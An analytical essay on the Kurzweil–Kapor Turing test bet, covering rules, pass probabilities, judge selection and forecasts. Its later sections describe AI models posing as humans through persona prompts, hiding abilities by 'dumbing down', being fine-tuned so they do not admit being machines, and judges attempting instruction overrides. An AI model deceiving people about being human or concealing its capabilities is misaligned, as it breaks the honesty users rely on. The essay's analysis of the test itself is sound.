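By the summer of 2026 the news had reached the general press. In *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) reported in The Week that two language models had convinced people they were human. That doesn't settle the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, whose rules require a separate session. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an official session or of a concession by either man, so the bet seems to be open, with about three years left.

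### The latest from both sides

Discussing the bet on a podcast in March 2025, Kurzweil said he had long expected about five years in which some people would claim a pass and others would not believe them, and he thought this period had begun (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025). He expected everyone to agree by 2029. He saw no reason to change his date and now considered it one of the more conservative forecasts. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he still stood by his forecast of around 2029.

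Kapor's last known comment on a claimed pass seems to be "Not at all", in 2014. He may be waiting until 2029, since he ended his 2002 statement by looking forward to comparing notes with Kurzweil that year.

The bettors could also settle early, as another pair on Long Bets did. Ted Seides had bet the investor Warren Buffett that hedge funds would outperform the S&P 500 share index. Gwern, an independent researcher who reviewed Long Bets in 2017, notes that Seides conceded in May 2017, when Buffett was about to win. Anyone could look up share prices to see who was winning that bet, but to concede early, Kapor would have to accept that a computer could pass a test that nobody had run, or that a different test was good enough.

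### How the wager differs from the published tests

| Test | Questioning time | Judges | Foils per machine | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, short games | Up to 5 minutes, shared by two candidates | Students and paid online participants | 1 | Judge picks the human |
| San Diego, long games | Up to 15 minutes, shared by two candidates | Paid online participants | 1 | Judge picks the human |
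| Christchurch | No limit; 14 minutes on average | Students and staff, without computer scientists or philosophers | 1 | Judge picks the human |
| Finland | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes, partly spent answering other judges | Ordinary participants | 1 | Judge picks the human, or is undecided |
| The wager | 2 hours with each candidate | Three people chosen by the committee | 3 | Two of three judges call the computer human, and its median rank matches or beats two foils' |

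The largest difference is time. Judges in the short San Diego games had about two and a half minutes per candidate, while a judge in the wager has two hours, 48 times as long. At the pace of the 15-minute games, an interview of that length would run to about 176 messages.

The wager's result also depends much more on luck than the San Diego study's. The San Diego researchers averaged over hundreds of games, while a session with three trials produces only nine rankings of the computer, so a few odd verdicts could decide the bet either way.

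### The odds for a perfect imitator

Suppose that a computer is indistinguishable from the foils, so that each judge ranks the four candidates in a random order. Suppose also that each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The computer's chance of passing one trial is then 9/16, or 56%.

The human-or-machine verdicts make no difference here, because a candidate that two of the three judges call a machine also fails the ranking. It has two ranks of 1, and so a median of 1. Only one candidate can come last twice, so all the others have higher medians.

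In the ranking, a candidate has a median of 3 or more if at least two judges put it in their top two. Say that judge 1's top two are A and B. Judge 2 has six possible pairs to choose from:

- If judge 2 picks the same pair or the opposite pair (2 chances in 6), exactly two candidates end up with a median of 3 or more, whatever judge 3 does.
- If judge 2's pair has one candidate in common with judge 1's (4 chances in 6), the outcome depends on judge 3. Four of judge 3's six possible pairs give two such candidates, one gives three and one gives only one.

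| Candidates with a median of 3 or more | Chance | Candidates that meet the ranking rule, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 7/9 | 2 |
| Three | 1/9 | 3 |
| One | 1/9 | 3.25 |

The last row is higher because the computer only has to equal two foils, so ties count as successes. When a single candidate leads, the other three have medians of 1 or 2. In three-quarters of these cases one of them has a median of 1 and fails, while the two with a median of 2 pass along with the leader. In the remaining quarter all three tie at 2, and all four candidates pass. On average, the number that pass is:

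(7/9 × 2) + (1/9 × 3) + (1/9 × 3.25) = 2.25

The four candidates are equally likely to be among them, so each passes with a probability of 2.25 ÷ 4 = 9/16.

The rules leave open how many trials the computer must pass, and that choice could greatly change its odds. Over three trials, a perfect imitator, or a real person in the computer's place, would pass all three 18% of the time, at least two 59% of the time and at least one 92% of the time. The committee would have trouble defending a rule that requires all three, because most humans would fail it, or a rule that requires just one, because a fairly poor imitator could pass by luck.

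The judges may also be more suspicious if they aren't told that only one candidate is a machine. If each judge calls the bottom two candidates machines, the perfect imitator's chance in one trial falls to 50%. If each judge calls everyone but the top candidate a machine, it falls to 16%.

Agreement among the judges has less effect. If all three always produced the same random order, the computer would pass 50% of the time, when it came first or second.

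### Better and worse imitators

No real computer will be exactly as convincing as the average foil, but a lottery model of each ranking can account for the difference. The judge draws a ticket to decide first place, removes all of that candidate's tickets, and draws again for the next place. If each foil holds one ticket and the computer holds 2.7, the computer ranks above any given foil 73% of the time, which was GPT-4.5's win rate in the short San Diego games.

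| Win rate against one foil | Passes one trial | All three trials | At least two of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 0.5% | 8% | 43% |
| 40% | 39% | 6% | 34% | 78% |
| 50% | 56% | 18% | 59% | 92% |
| 59% (GPT-5, 15-minute games) | 71% | 36% | 80% | 98% |
| 73% (GPT-4.5, 5-minute games) | 90% | 72% | 97% | More than 99% |

If the computer must pass two of three trials, GPT-4.5 would be a strong favourite if it could keep the same win rate for two hours against the committee's judges, but that is a generous assumption. A trader on the prediction market Manifold pointed out in the comments on *AGI When?* that a judge can always hold the machine to 50% by choosing at random. Judges who know that earlier models won by writing casual slang can go further and stop treating slang as a sign of a human. For well-informed judges, the 50% row is probably a better guide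 to what a very good imitator could achieve.

The table treats the trials as independent. If the same judges sat in all three, they would probably react to the computer's persona in much the same way each time, which would make passing all three and passing none both more likely.

Kurzweil also has the advantage of being able to try more than once, since *A Wager on the Turing Test* provides for two early sessions before the final one. A perfect imitator that needs two of three trials has a 59% chance in one session, but over three sessions:

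1 − (1 − 0.593)^3 = 93%

Kapor has no equivalent advantage, because a failed session doesn't end the bet.

### Keeping a story straight for two hours

Kurzweil told TWiT that a computer would need "a personality that's consistent", and added, "We're getting there." A longer interview makes consistency harder to maintain because the computer has more chances to slip.

Suppose that in any five minutes the computer has a 1% chance of making a mistake that gives it away. In a five-minute game this hardly matters. But two hours contain 24 such periods, so the chance of at least one such mistake is:

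1 − 0.99^24 = 21%

If a judge who catches a mistake ranks the computer last, and otherwise ranks at random, the chance of passing a trial falls from 56% to 39%. If the computer has a 3% chance of giving itself away in each five minutes, it does so in 52% of interviews and passes 17% of trials. A model can therefore do very well in short games and still be unlikely to pass under the wager's rules.

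Still, these error rates are invented, and GPT-5's results in the 15-minute games are fairly encouraging for Kurzweil. Memory is also less of a problem than it was for early neural chatbots such as Meena. Two hours of continuous typing at 40 words a minute produces 4,800 words, which a current language model can easily take in at once. The model's makers can also write a detailed life story in advance and include it in the instructions.

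People also misremember dates and contradict themselves, so a computer that did neither in two hours might look suspicious. But it has to avoid mistakes only a machine would make, such as suddenly changing its tone or giving the same kind of answer to every emotional question.

The computer talks to three judges in each trial, for six hours altogether. The rules let the committee decide whether the judges can compare notes before they vote. If they can, the computer must also give all three a consistent story.

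### Judges who know what to look for

Kapor or his substitute on the committee can push for the smart, determined judges he described in 2002. Kurzweil may prefer ordinary people, so the choice of judges could depend largely on the third member, who does not appear to have been named yet.

Skilled judges could use methods that worked in San Diego, such as typing nonsense or trying to override the computer's instructions. They could try these on every candidate and, with two hours, go back to any answer that seemed odd. Statistical programs can also find differences that people miss, as the experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-5 showed.

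But a judge who pasted the answers into such a program would probably break the wager's rule against help from external computers. AI experts were also no better than other people at recognising humans. A judge who becomes suspicious of everyone may rank a foil last by mistake.

Nobody has published a test in which experts questioned a carefully prepared 2026 model for two hours. Given the results so far, Kurzweil has good reason to be confident if the judges are ordinary people, but Kapor's chances look considerably better if they have practised on the same kind of model.

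The choice of foils also matters. The computer has to match or beat two of the three, so a single dull or brilliant foil can't decide the result. But each foil has to chat for six hours per trial, and if two of them get bored and start giving short, vague answers, they will make the computer's task much easier.

### Who would build the entrant

Developers train the leading language models to be helpful and honest, and to say that they are machines. On Manifold, one trader argued that nobody would ever train an AI to lie to the extent that the test requires, and that this "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil loses under a literal reading of the rules.

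This is overstated, because GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 all posed as people when researchers gave them a suitable persona prompt, and nobody had to train them to lie. The trader's argument is stronger for a two-hour interview, in which a model may drift back to its usual manner or refuse to continue when a judge sincerely asks whether it is a machine. A team could reduce this risk by starting with a model whose parameters are public, such as LLaMA, and training it further on ordinary people's chats.

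The computer also has to hide its superhuman abilities. Kurzweil told TWiT that it would have to "dumb itself down", because anyone who can do four days' work in 40 seconds is obviously a computer. Persona prompts already do some of this by instructing the model to be ignorant of certain subjects. Skilled judges may look for implausibly selective ignorance, such as failing at simple algebra while easily following a complicated argument.

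Developers have little financial incentive to build such an imitator, because the winner's $20,000 goes to charity. CHIA reported in August 2026 that researchers had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years earlier. An AI company might also prefer not to advertise that its product can deceive people for hours.

However, an entrant no longer has to cost much. A small group can rent a model, write a persona and practise against volunteers, as university researchers have done. The publicity would be worth far more than the stake, and Kurzweil has his own reasons to find a team. When he gave the interview, he was working for Google, which has some of the strongest models. The lack of a commercial market seems more likely to affect how much preparation the entrant gets than to leave the test without an entrant.

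### Holding the session

Someone must also organise the event, and another trader doubted in the comments on Manifold's market that anybody had planned one. In 2017 Gwern found that Long Bets had been almost inactive for a decade and its website practically unusable for several years. But the service was still settling bets, and he knew of no complaints about how it had judged the nine or so that had finished.

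The session itself would be fairly cheap. In each trial the judges spend 24 hours on interviews and the foils spend 18, so for three trials:

3 × (24 + 18) = 126 hours of people's time

At $100 an hour this comes to $12,600, less than the stake. The committee would need more money for equipment, supervision and checks against cheating, such as a person secretly typing the computer's answers. The foundation has known the deadline since 2002 and could manage all of this.

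The disputes beforehand may be harder to manage. The committee has to agree on the judges, the foils, the instructions and the number of trials to pass, and each choice visibly favours one side. If the committee leaves these questions until late 2029, it may have time for only one session.

### What forecasters expect

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, to predict the outcome of the bet. In October 2025, the combined forecast from 525 people gave an 85% chance of a pass. Manifold quotes an earlier Metaculus forecast of about 88%, with a median date of July 2028, from when its own market opened. The passes published in 2025 therefore seem to have done little to raise the forecast.

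Manifold's traders, who bet with play money, have been much less sure. Their figures for the wager are:

| Date of the figure | Chance of a pass by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 60% |
| November 2025 | 52% |
| June 2026 | 54% |

The July figure comes from Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a small market that pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner. The other two come from a larger market on whether AI will pass the Long Bets version of the test. *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* lists that market at 52%, and Reeves, in *Manifold Creator*, lists it at 54%, with 985 traders. Because the figures come from different markets, they don't show a clear trend.

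In late 2025 Manifold also had a market with the same question as Barnett's, and it stood at 55%, so a difference in wording can't explain the gap between the two sites. The two groups disagreed. Some of the Metaculus forecasts may not have been updated in a long time, and Manifold's traders had little reason to tie up their play money for four years to correct a price.

Even Metaculus forecasters are less confident about a harder test. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine and the human foils try hard to prove that they are human. The median forecast was 10 March 2029 in August 2025 and 10 May 2029 in October, so forecasters thought a pass was about as far off in October as they had in August.

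The October forecast put a quarter of the probability before 9 November 2026 and another quarter after October 2033. Interpolating between the median and the later date gives about a 54% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, far below the 85% for the wager. If no such test has taken place since, the first quarter of the probability has gone. Removing it and changing nothing else leaves:

(54% − 25%) ÷ (100% − 25%) ≈ 39%

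Newer models are a reason for a higher figure. The wager's test may also be easier than the adversarial test, since its rules let the committee choose untrained judges.

Manifold's broader market on a high-quality test is a warning against reading too much into any one price. Its expected year was 2031 in April 2025, 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 in May 2026. The market covers years up to about 2050, and this figure is an average weighted by probability. For the average to be 2046, the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 could be no more than:

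(2050 − 2046) ÷ (2050 − 2029) = 19%

A month later, the narrower market gave a 54% chance of passing the Long Bets test by then. A pass on that test would presumably also count as high quality, so at least one of the two prices was badly wrong.

### Separating ability from luck and organisation

A forecast for the bet combines several different doubts. Leaving aside a concession, Kurzweil's chance of winning is roughly:

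chance of a session with a well-prepared computer × chance that the computer can match people for two hours × chance that such a computer passes

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the first two are 80% and 70%, and that there is one session in which the computer must pass two of three trials. A computer that exactly matches people then passes 59% of the time:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.59 = 33%

Removing all doubt about the session raises the chance of a pass to 41%, removing all doubt about the computer's ability raises it to 47%, and removing the luck in the scoring raises it to 56%. On these assumptions, the small number of judges and trials reduces Kurzweil's chance of winning more than either of the doubts that people usually discuss.

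The same calculation makes the 85% on Metaculus look high. Even if a session were certain to take place and the computer were a perfect imitator, the chance of passing two of three trials in a single session would be only 59%. To justify 85%, a forecaster has to expect something else as well, such as a lenient committee, extra sessions, a concession by Kapor or a computer that judges find more human than people. GPT-4.5 is evidence that such a computer is possible. If a computer could keep a 73% win rate for two hours, the illustrative figure would be 54%, and most of the remaining doubt would be about ability and organisation.

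Kurzweil could improve his chances by calling a session in 2027 or 2028. If the computer failed, its makers would learn which questions had exposed it and could prepare for the next attempt. Kapor's side would learn the same thing and could look for judges who ask those questions well.
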